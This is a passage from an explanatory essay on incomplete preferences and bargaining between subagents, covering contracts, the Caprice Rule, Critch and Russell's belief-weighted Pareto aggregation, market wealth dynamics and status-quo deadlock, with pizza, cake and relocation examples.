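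Contracts take effort to make, and the gains can be small. John and David each gain 0.048, about a twentieth of the difference between one pizza and the next on David's scale, so even a short argument over terms could cancel the gain. Another commenter suggested that subagents might dislike negotiating, or dislike leaving things to chance, and so prefer to keep the gaps. Wentworth and Lorell regard unclaimed gains in markets as a business opportunity, because a middleman could design the contracts and take a share. They ask why economists who deny that markets behave like single utility maximisers aren't already rich. A person's subagents have no such middleman, though a therapist might do some of the work.

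The premise about foresight fits least well with the rest. John and David judge each trade only by the pizza it gives them at once, yet they sign a contract for the sake of later trades. Wentworth and Lorell call this "inconsistent myopia" and admit that it is odd, except where a designer looks ahead on behalf of an agent that doesn't. If the subagents looked ahead while trading, they would value a pizza partly for what they could exchange it for. A mushroom pizza would be worth having if there were many vegetarians around who would trade sausage for it. Its value would fall as time ran out, or as the pair learned that there were fewer vegetarians than they thought. One fixed ranking of the five pizzas would no longer be enough, so the contract would have to specify a policy. Wentworth and Lorell expect their argument to survive this change but do not prove it.

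### Planning instead of signing

The philosopher Elliott Thornley had hoped to use incomplete preferences to design an AI that doesn't resist shutdown. He had already argued in *There are no coherence theorems* that arguments from exploitation rest on substantive assumptions that may well be false. He replied to Wentworth and Lorell that they had defeated only one way of acting on incomplete preferences, the "myopic veto rule", which refuses any trade that lowers any subagent's utility.

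Thornley's alternative, the Caprice Rule, compares whole sequences of trades. The agent rules out a sequence if another available one ends in something at least as good for every subagent and better for at least one. It then picks arbitrarily from the rest. Suppose John and David have mushroom and know they can swap it for anchovy and then the anchovy for pepperoni. Under the veto rule, they keep the mushroom. The Caprice Rule forbids this because both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. They take the anchovy, then either keep it or swap it for pepperoni. They need no contract, and anchovy and pepperoni remain unranked.

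But an agent that follows this rule is no longer a unanimity committee, because it may stop at anchovy, which leaves John worse off than he was with mushroom. A committee could protect him by letting its members veto plans instead of single trades. John would reject the plan that stops at anchovy, and both would accept the one that ends with pepperoni. David would then have to stick to the plan once the agent had anchovy, which is the same commitment the contract required. So looking ahead removes the deadlock only if the subagents are also bound by their agreement.

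Thornley presented the completeness argument with a dilemma. If an agent foresees its later options, it can plan for them and miss nothing. If it doesn't, it may end up with mushroom when it could have had pepperoni, but it never finds out, so it has no reason to change its preferences. He compared the second case to not buying a lottery ticket that would have won. The definition of a money pump in Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) favours Thornley here, because it requires the agent to end up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what decisions it faced.

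This leaves the case of a designer who looks ahead for a short-sighted agent. Thornley accepted that the designer might do well to complete the agent's preferences, but he showed that it isn't always possible to improve matters this way. Suppose the agent will face one of two situations with equal probability. In the first, choosing anchovy over mushroom would lead to a later offer of mushroom plus a penny. In the second, choosing mushroom would lead to a later offer of anchovy plus a penny. If the agent chooses mushroom with probability p, its chance of missing a better version of what it chose is

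0.5 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever p is. Fixing its choice in advance therefore gains nothing. If the first situation had a probability of 0.6, the designer could reduce the chance to 0.4 by making the agent always choose anchovy, but only an agent that looked ahead could avoid the loss altogether.

Petersen (2023) formalizes this reply in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. His rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, lets an agent choose any currently acceptable plan unless another currently acceptable plan strictly dominated it earlier. He proves that an agent using the rule with backward induction, which works out the last decisions first, never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. This holds when the agent is uncertain about what will happen, and the rule never requires the agent to choose something it likes less.

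Petersen also asks whether such an agent would gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete. Suppose John and David turn down pepperoni for anchovy, and then someone unexpectedly offers to swap the anchovy for mushroom. They have no ranking of mushroom against anchovy, but they must refuse, because they could have had pepperoni, which both prefer to mushroom. They now act as if they preferred anchovy to mushroom, which closes one gap in their preferences. Petersen shows that such surprises can close only some gaps. If the options fall into separate classes, with every pair within a class ranked and no pair across classes ranked, the choice between the best options of the different classes always stays open. The full pizza menu doesn't meet this condition, since John and David can rank sausage against both mushroom and anchovy but can't rank those two against each other.

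In the discussion of Petersen's results, Wentworth objected that once an agent chooses a plan, it acts as if its preferences were complete, so the gaps in them would all close at once. Petersen had already addressed a similar worry in the essay, with the example of a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water. In his reply to Wentworth, he added that an agent with such gaps might choose differently if it got the same options again. A single walk to the hay doesn't show whether the mule is indifferent between the two or can't compare them, but repeated choices can in principle. If someone added a little more water, an indifferent mule would always choose the water, while a mule that couldn't compare them might still choose the hay. Another participant concluded that if some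 complete ranking could always have produced what the agent did, a designer might as well build an agent with that ranking.

### Before or after the draw

A reader of the 2023 essay worked out a case in which the randomised contract performs badly. The only swaps offered are mushroom for anchovy, on average once, and anchovy for pepperoni, on average three times. To balance the two, John always waives his veto and David waives his with a probability of one third. If one offer of each kind arrives, in that order, the pair takes the anchovy but goes on to pepperoni only a third of the time. Otherwise they stay with anchovy and miss pepperoni, which both prefer to mushroom. Wentworth replied that he had never claimed this contract was the best possible, only that some contract improves on strongly incomplete preferences.

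Before the draw, the contract raises the pair's chance of completing the route from zero under the vetoes to one third, but in most cases the draw still leaves the route incomplete. It is debatable whether these failures count as missing a sure gain, because the pair ends up with anchovy, which David likes better than pepperoni. John loses, but he accepted that risk when he signed.

The same question arises when future offers are uncertain. Wentworth's main objection to the Caprice Rule was that real agents seldom know which trades will come up later. Thornley answered that the agent can treat each choice as a lottery over what might follow. Suppose John and David have mushroom, and if they take anchovy there is a 40 per cent chance that someone will then offer pepperoni. A commenter argued that keeping mushroom in a case like this is a dominated strategy, because taking anchovy leads to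 pepperoni if the offer comes, which is better than mushroom, and leaves them with anchovy if it doesn't, which is not worse than mushroom for the pair as a whole. But John's expected utility from taking the anchovy is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8, less than the 2 he gets from mushroom, so his veto doesn't give up a trade that both subagents expect to benefit from.

Thornley objected that the commenter's standard leads to preferences that go in circles. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, give a neat example, which works with pizzas too. Each column is equally likely:

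| Gamble | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom |
| Second | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
| Third | Anchovy | Mushroom | Pepperoni |

In case 1, the first gamble gives a better result than the second, and in the other two cases the results are unranked, so by the commenter's standard the first gamble is better. By the same reasoning, the second is better than the third, and the third is better than the first. Yet all three gambles give the same one-in-three chance of each pizza. Each is worth 2 to John and 2 to David, so subagents who go by expected utility would not care which one they got.

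Francis and Gustafsson hold that an agent should judge gambles by their overall chances. If one gamble gives the same chances of better results, the agent should prefer it, even if the results that actually occur can't be ranked against each other. In their example, someone can take a job with $160,000 and 35 days' holiday, or a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The toss is worse on average for both money and holidays, so someone who values both in proportion to their amount should turn it down, even if she can't rank the first package against either of the other two. If she had one subagent for money and one for holidays, both would vote against the toss.

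Francis and Gustafsson's principle supports Wentworth and Lorell on randomisation, because moving 4.8 percentage points from mushroom to pepperoni improves the overall chances. It doesn't show that preferences must be complete. In the same paper, they note that exploitation arguments against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against circular preferences. They also cite a new argument for completeness by Gustafsson, so the question is still open among philosophers.

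### Would the agent change itself?

Whether an agent that can rewrite its own preferences stays deadlocked depends on how it handles its subagents' vetoes. If the subagents look ahead when redesigning the agent but will veto trades one at a time afterwards, they have a reason to remove the vetoes wherever a contract would benefit them all. The deadlock between mushroom and pepperoni is unstable in such an agent if the gains outweigh the downsides of the change.

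An agent that already plans ahead misses nothing, so it has no such reason to fill its gaps, but it may have no reason to keep them either. Thornley acknowledged this as a serious limitation for anyone who wants the gaps to last. Agents usually protect their preferences because a changed preference would lead them to choose things they now consider worse. But turning a gap into a preference for anchovy over pepperoni would lead the agent to choose anchovy, which it doesn't now consider worse. He mentioned two possible remedies but had not settled on either. One is an argument by Tim L. Williamson that filling a gap will often lead to other choices that the agent now considers bad. The other is to train the agent to value its pattern of preferences for its own sake.

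Filling the gaps doesn't always make an agent move. When Marta's town lay on the frontier of her quarter circle, no contract could offer both subagents more. If they agreed anyway to merge into a single utility function, each would insist on expecting at least what it already had. Only the weights that keep her in the town meet this condition, so she would stay without either subagent having to veto a move.

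## Weights that shift with beliefs

Fixed weights suit subagents that agree about what is likely to happen. If they disagree, they may all expect to do better under a policy that changes the weights as evidence arrives. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) works out how the weights must change, and *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) presents the same result with a fuller proof. Both papers are about separate parties who share a machine.

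### A bet about a cake

In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

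A robot that maximises a weighted sum with fixed weights can't carry out this policy. Let Alice's weight be r and Bob's 1 − r. Once the robot has seen the cake, the sum is 30r if Alice gets everything, 20 if they share, and 30(1 − r) if Bob gets everything, whatever the colour. The robot therefore gives everything to Alice if r is above two thirds, gives everything to Bob if r is below one third, and has them share if r is in between. At exactly two thirds, sharing ties with giving everything to Alice, so the robot could let the colour break the tie, but Bob would still expect at most 20. At one third, the same is true of Alice. So at least one of them expects less than 27, whatever the weights.

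### The rule for changing the weights

The theorem applies to a partially observed decision process that runs for a fixed number of steps. At each step, the agent can't see the state of the world directly. It receives an observation that depends on the state, then takes an action that affects the next state. It remembers everything it has observed and done.

Each party has its own model of this process, which gives probabilities for the first state, for each later state given the previous state and action, and for the observations each state produces. Each party also has a utility function over the whole sequence of states. The models must have the same actions, observations and number of steps, but they can differ in everything else. The parties still disagree even though they know each other's beliefs.

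A policy is Pareto optimal here if it leaves no room for a Pareto improvement when each party calculates its expected utility from its own model. Critch and Russell prove that every such policy has a pair of starting weights, w₁ and w₂, and that after any history it chooses the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂.

P₁ is the probability of the observations so far under the first party's original model, taking the agent's actions as given. E₁ is the utility that the first party expects from the action after updating its model on those observations. P₂ and E₂ are the same quantities for the second party. E₁ and E₂ also depend on what the agent will do later, so one finds the policy by working backwards from the last step.

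Only the ratio of the two weights matters, so we can rescale them to add up to 1 after each observation. If the parties gave the latest observation probabilities of p₁ and p₂, the first party's new weight is

w₁p₁ / (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂).

Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each. If the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.9 and Bob's becomes 0.1. The weighted sum is then 27 for giving Alice everything, 20 for sharing and 3 for giving Bob everything, so the robot gives the cake to Alice. If the cake is green, it gives the cake to Bob.

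### Why the rule follows from Bayes' theorem

The proof starts by plotting every policy as a point, with the two parties' expected utilities as its coordinates. The agent may also pick a policy at random before it begins, which fills in the gaps between the points and produces a convex polygon. Every point on the Pareto frontier of this polygon maximises a weighted sum w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ for some weights w₁ and w₂. These weights are fixed, but they apply to the utility each party expects before the first observation.

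The weights can be treated as the probabilities of a single imaginary agent who believes that someone tossed a biased coin before the process began. With probability w₁, the world works as the first party believes and that party's utility function is correct; with probability w₂, the same is true of the second party. The agent never sees the coin. Its expected utility from a policy is w₁u₁ + w₂u₂, so its best policies are exactly those that maximise the weighted sum.

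The imaginary agent has one set of beliefs and one utility function, so it learns about the coin by Bayes' rule. After the observations, its probability that the coin favoured the first party is w₁P₁ / (w₁P₁ + w₂P₂). It multiplies each party's expected utility by the revised probability that the coin favoured that party and chooses the action with the highest total, which is the rule above. If the parties have the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal, so the weights never change and the result is Harsanyi's weighted sum.

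A policy that follows the rule is certain to be Pareto optimal only if both starting weights are positive. If Bob's weight were zero and Alice valued two actions equally, the robot would have no reason to choose the one that was better for Bob.

### Two subagents and a monthly figure

Suppose Marta is choosing a home on her quarter circle, and her subagents disagree about whether next month's figure for new jobs in the region will rise. The career subagent puts the chance at 0.9 and the family subagent at 0.3. For simplicity, assume the figure doesn't change what any home is worth to either of them. They start with weights of 0.5 each.

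If the figure rises, the weighted probabilities are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so the new weights are 0.75 and 0.25. After a second rise, they are 0.9 and 0.1. The table shows which home Marta would choose after each possible record, if she moved at that point:

| Figures so far | Career weight | Family weight | Utilities of the chosen home |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | (7.07, 7.07) |
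| Rise | 0.75 | 0.25 | (9.49, 3.16) |
| Fall | 0.125 | 0.875 | (1.41, 9.90) |
| Rise, rise | 0.9 | 0.1 | (9.94, 1.10) |
| One of each | 0.3 | 0.7 | (3.94, 9.19) |
| Fall, fall | 0.02 | 0.98 | (0.20, 10.00) |

A fall changes the weights more than a rise does because the career subagent gave a fall a probability of only 0.1. If both subagents had given a rise a probability of 0.9, the weights would have stayed at 0.5 after any record of rises and falls.

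Critch interprets the shift as the settling of a bet. If Marta waits for one figure and then moves, the career subagent expects 0.9 × 9.49 + 0.1 × 1.41 = 8.68, and the family subagent expects 0.3 × 3.16 + 0.7 × 9.90 = 7.88. Both prefer this to the 7.07 they would get by settling in the middle at once. Because they disagree, each can also expect its own weight to rise, from 0.5 to 0.69. By their own estimates, waiting for two figures is worth 8.76 to the career subagent and 8.86 to the family subagent. A policy is not Pareto optimal if it leaves out a bet of this kind that both sides would accept.

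### What changes inside one agent

Critch and Russell have in mind parties such as two nations that share an AI system, or family members who share a household robot. Each party may have seen things that the others haven't. Critch points out that if Alice knew Bob had extra information, she might offer him a larger weight in return for it. Marta's subagents share one memory, so they have less information to trade. They can still disagree if they began with different assumptions, but it is an open question whether the parts of a real person hold separate beliefs in this sense. The career subagent may be optimistic about jobs only because Marta likes to imagine a successful career.

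The mathematics also applies to subagents with the same utility function but different beliefs. The shifts in weight are then ordinary learning about which forecast is better. Bewley's undecided buyer, who put the chance of rain between 40 and 60 per cent, wouldn't pay 0.49 for a ticket worth 1 if it rained. If two subagents at the ends of that range merged with equal weights, she would put the chance at 50 per cent and buy the ticket, so her inertia would end without any change in what she wanted.

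When the utility functions also differ, evidence about the world changes what the merged agent pursues. Critch compares this to some people's feeling that they can answer a moral question by observing the world. A person who followed the rule might feel that she had discovered the importance of her career, when she had only learned that jobs had increased. Critch stresses that the hidden coin is a fiction. It ties each party's beliefs to its utility function, even if the party keeps the two completely separate.

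The rule also depends on the subagents' beliefs, which they may have a reason to misstate. If the starting weights stayed at 0.5 and the career subagent reported a 0.8 chance of a rise instead of its real estimate of 0.9, its expected utility by its real beliefs would increase from 8.68 to 8.70. It would lose a little utility after a rise but more than make up for it after a fall. Critch lists honest reporting among the problems that his theorem leaves unsolved.

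### A robot on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent that follows the rule. It moves around a grid called FrozenLake, where the ice may be slippery. The first party wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes every move succeeds. The second party wants it to reach goal 2 and believes each move goes astray with probability 0.2.

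When the ice was not slippery, the agent set off towards goal 2. Each successful move multiplied the ratio of the first party's weight to the second's by 1/0.8, or 1.25. After eight successes in a row, the ratio was about six times its starting value, and the agent turned towards goal 1. When the ice was slippery, the first move happened to go astray. The first party had ruled this out, so its weight fell to zero and the agent headed for goal 2. No later observation could have restored that weight, because each update multiplies the existing weight.

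Desai and colleagues also estimated the reward the losing party would have expected at each stage, by simulating 100 runs from each point on the agent's path using that party's own model. On the firm ice, the second party's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned away from its goal, and then fell sharply. On the slippery ice, the first party's expected reward disappeared after one move. A party whose expected reward has dropped like this might want to withdraw from the deal.

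The experiment confirms that a program can carry out the policy, but the test was easy. In reviews published by the NIPS conference (2018), one reviewer noted that the problem had very few states and the agent could see which one it was in, although the theorem also covers agents that can't. The same reviewer objected to the name "reinforcement learning" because the agent calculates its policy from models it already has instead of learning from rewards. Another doubted that human parties would insist on Pareto optimality, since people often seem to prefer a fairer outcome. That objection is weaker within one agent, unless its subagents care about fairness to each other.

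### How the status quo fixes the starting weights

The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights. A policy that serves Alice and ignores Bob can be Pareto optimal, but Bob wouldn't agree to it if he could do better alone. Critch notes that his theorem leaves out each party's best alternative to an agreement. Marta's subagents have to bargain over whole policies, with staying in the town as their fallback.

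Suppose they use Nash's rule before the jobs figure comes out, and Marta will move once she has seen it. As before, each starting weight is proportional to one divided by that subagent's expected gain over staying. The table gives the career subagent's number first in each pair:

| Staying is worth | Starting weights | Weights after a rise | Weights after a fall | Expected utilities before the figure |
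|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.48, 0.52 | 0.74, 0.26 | 0.12, 0.88 | (8.60, 7.96) |
| (6, 0) | 0.69, 0.31 | 0.87, 0.13 | 0.24, 0.76 | (9.20, 7.12) |
| (6, 8) | 0.32, 0.68 | 0.59, 0.41 | 0.06, 0.94 | (7.46, 8.70) |

In every row, a rise triples the ratio of the career weight to the family weight, and a fall divides it by seven. The fallback affects the starting ratio but not the factor by which the evidence changes it. When staying is worth (6, 0), the career subagent has a weight of 0.24 after a fall, twice its weight when staying is worth (0, 0).

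The last row shows that disagreement can end inertia. In the town worth (6, 8), at least one subagent would veto a move to any particular home, but neither vetoes the policy in the table. If the figure rises, Marta moves to a home worth (8.21, 5.71), and if it falls, she moves to one worth (0.68, 9.98). Each subagent expects to gain because it expects the figure to move in its favor. Whichever is wrong will be worse off than in the town and will wish it could call off the move.

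Sometimes the weights don't determine the policy. In the cake example, any starting weight for Alice between about 0.18 and 0.82 leads to the same bet, so a modest improvement in her fallback changes nothing. But if her fallback is worth 24 and Bob's is worth 0, Nash's rule gives her 28.5 and Bob 20.25. The starting weights are then about 0.82 and 0.18, at the edge of the range, and after a green cake the robot is indifferent between sharing it and giving it all to Bob. To carry out the agreement, it must share with a probability of 75 per cent and give Bob everything otherwise. The weights don't determine this probability, so the agreement has to specify how the robot breaks ties. Critch suggests removing the ties by adjusting the utility functions slightly so that the frontier is curved.

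### Wealth in a market follows the same ratio

Markets can shift influence towards better forecasters in the same way. In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley (2006) describe traders who buy assets that each pay out in one state of the world. In their leading example, the traders have logarithmic utility and are equally patient. They all save the same fraction of their wealth, and each trader divides her savings among the assets in proportion to the probabilities she gives the states.

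Suppose two such traders begin with half the wealth each, and one gives a rise in the jobs figure a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.3. The price of the asset that pays after a rise is the average of their probabilities weighted by wealth, which is 0.6. If the figure rises, the first trader's share of the wealth becomes 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.6, or 75 per cent. The price then goes up to 0.75, and a second rise brings her share to 90 per cent. These shares match Marta's weights. Blume and Easley conclude that "the market is a Bayesian learner".

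They also work out that if one trader has the correct probabilities and the others don't, her share approaches 100 per cent. If nobody does, nearly all the wealth goes to the trader whose beliefs are closest to the truth by a measure called relative entropy, which is the average of the logarithm of the true probability divided by the trader's probability. If the figure rises in 60 per cent of months, the two forecasts are equally far off in percentage points, but the relative entropy is 0.31 for the forecast of 0.9 and 0.19 for the forecast of 0.3. The trader who said 0.9 loses in the long run because she was too confident. If Marta's subagents never revised forecasts like these, the family subagent would end up with almost all the weight, and the compromise between them would disappear.

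Differences in patience have a similar effect. A trader who cares more about the future saves more, so her share can grow even if her forecasts are slightly worse. Blume and Easley (2006) show in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* that in any Pareto optimal allocation, only beliefs and patience determine who survives. The result can fail when markets are incomplete, that is, when people can't trade on every possible event. It might also fail for subagents if they can make only some of the bets they would like.

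### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

Marta's subagents both accept the bet on the jobs figure, but they can't both be right about it. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls such agreement spurious because people share a preference without sharing the reasons for it. He argues that it should not bind a policymaker deciding on everyone's behalf, even if everyone is fully rational.

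*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) illustrates this with a duel. Each of two gentlemen values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and dying at −5. Each is at least 85 per cent sure that he will win, so each expects at least 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 from fighting. Both therefore prefer to fight, although only one of them can survive. If they agreed that each had an even chance of winning, both would expect −2 from fighting and prefer to call off the duel.

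Gilboa and colleagues propose that a group should have to respect unanimity only when everyone agrees on the probabilities involved. Under their condition, if every member is indifferent between two options whose probabilities they all agree on, the group must be too. They prove that this holds exactly when the group's utility function and its probabilities are each a linear combination of the members'. Averaging Alice's and Bob's forecasts makes red and green equally likely, so the bet over the cake is worth only 15 to each of them, while sharing is worth 20. For Marta, averaging makes the chance of a rise 0.6, so her original bet is worth 6.26 to the career subagent and 5.86 to the family subagent, less than the 7.07 each would get from a home in the middle.

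An agent built on these averages would still learn from the figures as they came in, using Bayes' rule to shift its beliefs towards the subagent that forecast them better. But its weights on career and family would stay the same, because knowing more about jobs would not make Marta's career matter more. Critch and Russell's agent can't keep its weights separate from its beliefs like this, because it rejects any policy that both parties expect to be worse than another, whatever their reasons.

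*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) offers a different test, which a change passes only if a single set of beliefs could justify it for everyone. Marta's original bet fails when the alternative is the home in the middle, because the career subagent gains only if the chance of a rise is above 70 per cent and the family subagent gains only if it is below 42 per cent. The bet that got her out of the town worth (6, 8) also fails, because the two subagents need chances above 71 per cent and below 46 per cent. Moving from a town worth (0, 0) to the middle of the arc passes, since both subagents gain whether or not the figure rises.

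Agreement on probabilities can also mislead. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) identifies a remaining weakness of the 2004 condition, called complementary ignorance, in which people agree about the chances only because each knows something different. Suppose a lamp is on exactly when two switches match, and two people have each seen one switch. Both may put the chance that it is on at 50 per cent, although together they know the answer. Subagents with a shared memory should rarely have this problem. Another condition, which *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) traces to Danan and co-authors, requires a group to respect unanimity when tastes agree, even if beliefs differ. It would cover the two subagents of Bewley's ticket buyer but not Marta's subagents, who want different homes.

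Spurious unanimity seems a stronger objection to bets inside one agent than to bets between people. One can defend two adults' right to bet their own money, but Marta would be betting where she lives on a disagreement she could try to resolve by looking at the evidence. She might reasonably refuse to let her subagents bet. But if they hold vetoes and she can't stop them from betting, Critch's result describes the policy we should expect them to reach, because under any other policy, both would want to renegotiate before the figure came out.

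In the town worth (6, 8), a ban on such bets would keep Marta where she is. She would be passing up a Pareto improvement by the subagents' separate estimates, but not by any estimate they could share.

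## Bargaining once or at every step

Once the jobs figure is out, the subagent of Marta's that lost the bet would like to call it off. In Critch and Russell's theorem it can't, because the agent carries out a single policy that the subagents agreed on at the start. If subagents can back out or bargain again over each decision, they reach different outcomes, and often both do worse.

### Agreements that either subagent can leave

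Suppose the two subagents are dividing Marta's free time, which adds up to one unit. Each gets utility ln x from a share of x, so an extra hour matters more to a subagent that has little time. In the status quo, each gets 0.3 and Marta wastes the other 0.4. With logarithmic utility, the division that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities gives each subagent a share equal to its weight.

The subagents start with weights of 0.5 each. As before, the career subagent puts the chance of a rise in the jobs figure at 0.9 and the family subagent puts it at 0.3. If the figure rises, the likelihood rule changes the weights to 0.75 for the career subagent and 0.25 for the family subagent. The family subagent would then get 0.25, but it can get 0.3 by returning to the status quo, so it withdraws. This also reduces the career subagent's share from 0.75 to 0.3. To prevent withdrawal after a rise,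 the agreement must therefore give the family subagent 0.3, which leaves 0.7 for the career subagent. After a fall, the weights would be 0.125 and 0.875, and the career subagent would withdraw unless it got 0.3.

Each pair in the table lists the career subagent's share first. The last two columns show the guaranteed share that each subagent, before seeing the figure, would value as much as the arrangement.

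| Arrangement | Shares after a rise | Shares after a fall | Value to career | Value to family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding agreement | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.125, 0.875 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Either can return to the status quo | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| New Nash bargain after the figure | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The right to withdraw makes the bet smaller. The career subagent gains slightly because it no longer risks falling to 0.125, while the family subagent loses somewhat more than that. Both still prefer the smaller bet to an even split. Bargaining again once the figure is known eliminates the bet, because the two subagents then have the same amount to gain over the status quo, and Nash's rule splits the time evenly whatever the figure was. So if a subagent that withdrew could expect new negotiations instead of the old status quo, the loser would always withdraw,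 and neither subagent could profit from its forecast.

Economists study such agreements in models of limited commitment. Jonathan Thomas and Tim Worrall used these models to analyse wage contracts, Narayana Kocherlakota applied them to people who insure each other, and Albert Marcet and Ramon Marimon developed a general method for solving them. When the parties share the same beliefs, their weights stay constant until one of them would rather leave. That party's participation constraint then binds, and its weight rises just enough to keep it in the agreement. If the parties have different beliefs, the likelihood rule adjusts the weights first, and any binding constraint then corrects them.

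Villagers who help each other after bad harvests are a standard example of people whose promises no court will enforce. *Informal Insurance Arrangements in Village Economies*, by Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, assumes that a household that breaks its word faces only limited penalties. The paper derives an updating rule for two households that cannot store goods. Each state of the world has a range of sustainable divisions. If the previous division lies within the new range, it continues; otherwise it moves to the nearest edge of that range.

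Suppose the career subagent's share can be anything from 0.3 to 0.7 in an ordinary month, but has to be between 0.6 and 0.8 while a rival firm is trying to hire Marta. If its share starts at 0.5, it rises to 0.6 when the firm calls. It stays at 0.6 after the firm loses interest, because 0.6 is within the ordinary range. *Interlude*, a chapter of online notes on risk-sharing, contrasts this with an older model by Coate and Ravallion in which transfers depend only on the current state, so the share would go back to 0.5.

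Data from three Indian villages partly support the rule with a memory. In *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002) found that the rule fully explained how households' consumption responded to their incomes over time, but not how consumption was distributed across households.

A subagent that looks ahead may accept less than its status quo share for a while. Suppose there are two monthly figures, Marta divides her time after each, and a subagent that withdraws can't come back. If the first figure rises, the family subagent gets only 0.25, less than its status quo share of 0.3. It stays because it thinks the next figure has a 70 per cent chance of falling, which would bring its share to 0.7. Even if the figure rises again, its share can't drop below 0.3. Given these prospects, it would accept as little as 0.17 this month. If it could leave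 for a month and then rejoin on the same terms, it would leave whenever it was offered less than 0.3, so its share would have to be at least 0.3 every month.

### When each agreement becomes the next status quo

Marta can usually take back an evening, but a house she has sold is hard to get back. Once she has moved, her new home becomes the status quo, and so the fallback for whatever her subagents bargain over next.

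Suppose life in the town is worth (0, 0) and at first Marta can only rearrange her life there. One arrangement is worth 6 to the career subagent and nothing to the family subagent. Another is worth nothing to the career subagent and 2 to the family subagent. She can mix the two, so the feasible outcomes form a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 2). Nash's rule picks the middle of the long side, (3, 1). A year later she realises that she could live anywhere on the road from the village to the capital, where the outcomes lie on the quarter circle of radius 10. Bargaining from (3, 1), her subagents settle on a home worth about (7.63, 6.46). If she had thought of the road first, they would have settled on about (7.07, 7.07), and neither would have preferred any outcome in the triangle afterwards.

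So the family subagent permanently loses about 0.61 because Marta considered the small changes first. If it foresaw this, it might turn down the deal at (3, 1), even though the deal is better for it than the town. With the deal, it gains 1 unit for as long as Marta stays in the town and loses 0.61 for as long as she lives on the road. If it weights all years equally, it would prefer no deal in the town when Marta will spend more than about 1.65 times as long on the road as she has left in the town.

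Dziuda and Loeper (2011), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, credit Ehud Kalai with introducing the evolving status quo into this part of bargaining theory in 1977. Kalai asked which rules give the same result whether the parties bargain in steps or all at once. Under some mild further conditions, the only such rules are proportional ones, which always divide the gains in a fixed ratio. If the ratio is one to one, the subagents move to (1.5, 1.5) in the triangle and then to (7.07, 7.07) on the road, the same point they would have reached by bargaining once. If it is three to one in favour of career, they move to (3, 1) and then to (9.49, 3.16). Each step continues along the same straight line, so the intermediate stop doesn't change where they end up.

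Unlike Nash's rule, the one-to-one rule needs a common unit for career and family. If we doubled all the family subagent's utilities, its preferences would stay the same, but the one-to-one rule would now select the home that was worth (8.94, 4.47) to Marta's subagents on the old scales. An agent that can't compare its subagents' gains therefore can't safely use a proportional rule to bargain in steps. It can still avoid the problem by bargaining over all the issues at once, if it knows in time what they are.

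### Vetoing a change that both want

A subagent can also reject a change that would help both subagents today because it fears a worse fallback later. Suppose Marta works part-time. In one month out of ten, work is busy and full-time hours are better by 2 for both subagents, perhaps because the overtime pays for her parents' new roof. In another one out of ten, her parents are ill and part-time hours are better by 2 for both. In the other eight, full-time hours are better by 1 for the career subagent and worse by 1 for the family subagent. The months come in random order, and her hours stay the same until both subagents agree to change them.

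When a rush begins, the family subagent would gain 2 that month from full-time hours. But on average, four ordinary months will pass before the next rush or illness, and in each of them the career subagent will veto a return to part-time. The family subagent expects to lose 4 to gain 2, so it refuses. If Marta had been working full-time when her parents fell ill, the career subagent would have refused to cut her hours for the same reason. Once each subagent realises that the other will refuse even in months when both would gain, it expects any concession to last forever rather than four months. This makes both even less willing to concede, so Marta never changes her hours.

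This inertia is wasteful. If full-time hours ended automatically with the rush, both subagents would accept them and gain 2 each time.

Dziuda and Loeper use the United States budget as an example. All parties may want more spending in a recession and less in a boom, but they disagree in normal times. Fiscal conservatives may oppose extra spending in a recession because they expect liberals to veto later cuts, and liberals may oppose cuts in a boom because they expect conservatives to veto later increases. In Dziuda and Loeper's model, two players choose between two policies in every period. Their preferences shift at random, and the last policy continues unless both vote to replace it. Each player leans towards one policy and votes for the other only if its immediate advantage is large enough.

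A player leans towards the option it wants when the two players disagree, even if it prefers the other option on average. Suppose full-time hours suited both of Marta's subagents in most months, but the family subagent wanted part-time whenever they disagreed. It would still lean towards part-time, because the fallback matters to it only when they disagree.

The published version, Dziuda and Loeper (2016), shows that even players with arbitrarily similar preferences can deadlock completely if they are patient enough. Patience makes the future fallback more important to the players, so they defend it harder and disagree more often. Each policy then lasts longer, which makes the fallback matter even more. An agent with far-sighted subagents could therefore be more inert than one with short-sighted subagents.

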